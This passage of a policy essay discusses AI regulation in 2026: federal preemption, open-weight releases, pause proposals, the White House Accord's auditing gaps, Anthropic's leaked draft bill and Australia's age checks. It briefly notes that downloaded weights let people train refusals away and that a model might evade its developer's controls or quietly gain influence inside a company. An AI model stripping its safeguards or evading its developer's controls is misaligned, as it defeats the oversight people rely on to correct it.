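The states themselves want Congress to act. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged it to set up a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). In November the National Governors Association proposed that Washington handle national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, *‘Humans must stay in control’*, 2026). So the dispute is largely over whether states should be allowed to set stricter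 rules than the federal ones. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

In the Senate talks, work on one danger has also taken time from work on another. Stan reports that before the August recess Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety.

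### Should companies publish their models' weights?

Even people who share a framing disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Geoffrey Hinton has compared releasing the weights of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so any flaw researchers find later will remain in those copies.

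Mark Zuckerberg made the opposite case in 2024, when Meta was the leading American publisher of open weights. He argued that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that keeping models closed wouldn't stop China from stealing them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as AI approached superintelligence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models because they could become global standards and spread American values. Many people in Washington would rather companies in Jakarta or Nairobi built on free American models than on free Chinese ones.

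The arguments about competition conflict with each other. The US government now requires a licence before a few hundred advanced chips can serve a Chinese company in Malaysia. Yet an American developer can publish a model that took far more chips to train, and the same Chinese company can download it free. The Biden administration had planned export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open ones. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule formally removes the classification for model weights.

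Whether a company should publish a model's weights depends largely on what is already available. If a Chinese laboratory has released an equally capable model, withholding the American one protects almost nobody. If the American model is well ahead, publishing it immediately gives China and criminals the same capabilities. A government could therefore let companies publish models that are no more dangerous than those already in circulation and restrict the rest. This rule would satisfy many security officials, but it would do less for people who value open weights as a check on concentrated power, because companies would keep their strongest models to themselves. Open weights are a limited check anyway, since anyone running a frontier model for millions of people still needs a data centre.

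Open weights also create a problem for rules against online harms. SB 243 places duties on operators, but a teenager who runs a downloaded companion chatbot on a home computer has no operator to check their age, remind them to take a break or answer a lawsuit.

### Should anyone pause?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and two political opponents, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

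Some people who are frightened of AI, such as Dario Amodei, still oppose a pause in training new models because of competition with China. A pause matters less to people worried about online harms, because it would leave today's chatbots on teenagers' phones. People who fear concentrated power can argue for or against a pause, because it would stop a company from building a system that might dominate everyone else but would give wide powers to the officials enforcing it.

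A ban also has to define what it prohibits. Nobody can be certain before training whether a model will be a superintelligence, so a ban that applies only once one exists may come too late. The Sanders–Casar bill therefore also prohibits the precursor traits. But the earlier a ban applies, the more ordinary AI it covers, and the libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise systems people already use. Casar's narrower ban has a similar difficulty. AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, so legislators would have to define when an engineer using a very good coding tool becomes a supervisor of AI that is improving itself.

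Congress could answer the objection about China by passing a pause that took effect only when China adopted one that inspectors could check. The United States would then not risk falling behind by pausing alone. But no pause would begin until the two governments had agreed on inspections, and that could be too late to avert the danger.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, a team to monitor them, outside audits and board supervision, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed that each company would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each company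 is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance.

The Accord includes the outside audits that people who fear catastrophe have wanted for years, but people who fear losing to China can accept them because they are voluntary and needn't slow anyone down. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the deadlines concerns children or the labelling of AI content.

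The commitments have large gaps. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release several models the following year and still keep its promise.

Each company also chooses its own auditor, who will hope to be hired again. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied such an arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Measuring an AI model's safety is much harder than measuring pollution, so a lenient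 auditor would be harder to catch. The White House could adopt the central fund and random assignment without making anyone wait longer for a model.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill addresses risks from the catastrophe framing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. Independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay, would assess frontier developers and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack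 or a model evading its developer's controls. BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) adds that a federal judge would make the final decision and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 uses similar figures to help define the risks a company must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may step in. The word "imminent" makes that limit stricter, because a model that slowly gains influence inside a company might not pose an imminent danger until it was too late to remove it. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of suicides a year wouldn't qualify either, since those deaths would have none of the three listed causes.

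Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A law that lists when the government may act can imply that it may not act in other cases. In June the government had suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models without any such law.

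Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's proposals for slowing down were too new to be in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it because a draft that a company gives legislators can become the starting point for negotiation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

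The draft is hard to classify because it rests on the alarming view of the danger but leaves the government little room to act on it. One explanation is that a weaker bill has a better chance of passing. Another is that Anthropic sells frontier models and would have to comply with whatever Congress passed. Both may be true, and legislators can judge the text without knowing which mattered more.

### Australia's different order

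Australia has put online harms first more clearly than the United States. Since 10 December 2025 its law has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. By mid-January 2026 the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Codes that took effect in March 2026 extended age checks to AI companions that can hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

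The government was much gentler with AI developers. In 2024 it had proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute instead.

This order of priorities makes sense even if Australians fear superintelligence as much as Americans do. Australia has no company that builds frontier models, so an Australian pause wouldn't stop any frontier development, and an Australian licence could at most keep a foreign model out of the local market. The government has far more control over which apps Australian children can use. American legislators oversee most of the world's leading AI companies, so they can't cite a lack of control as a reason to leave frontier models alone.
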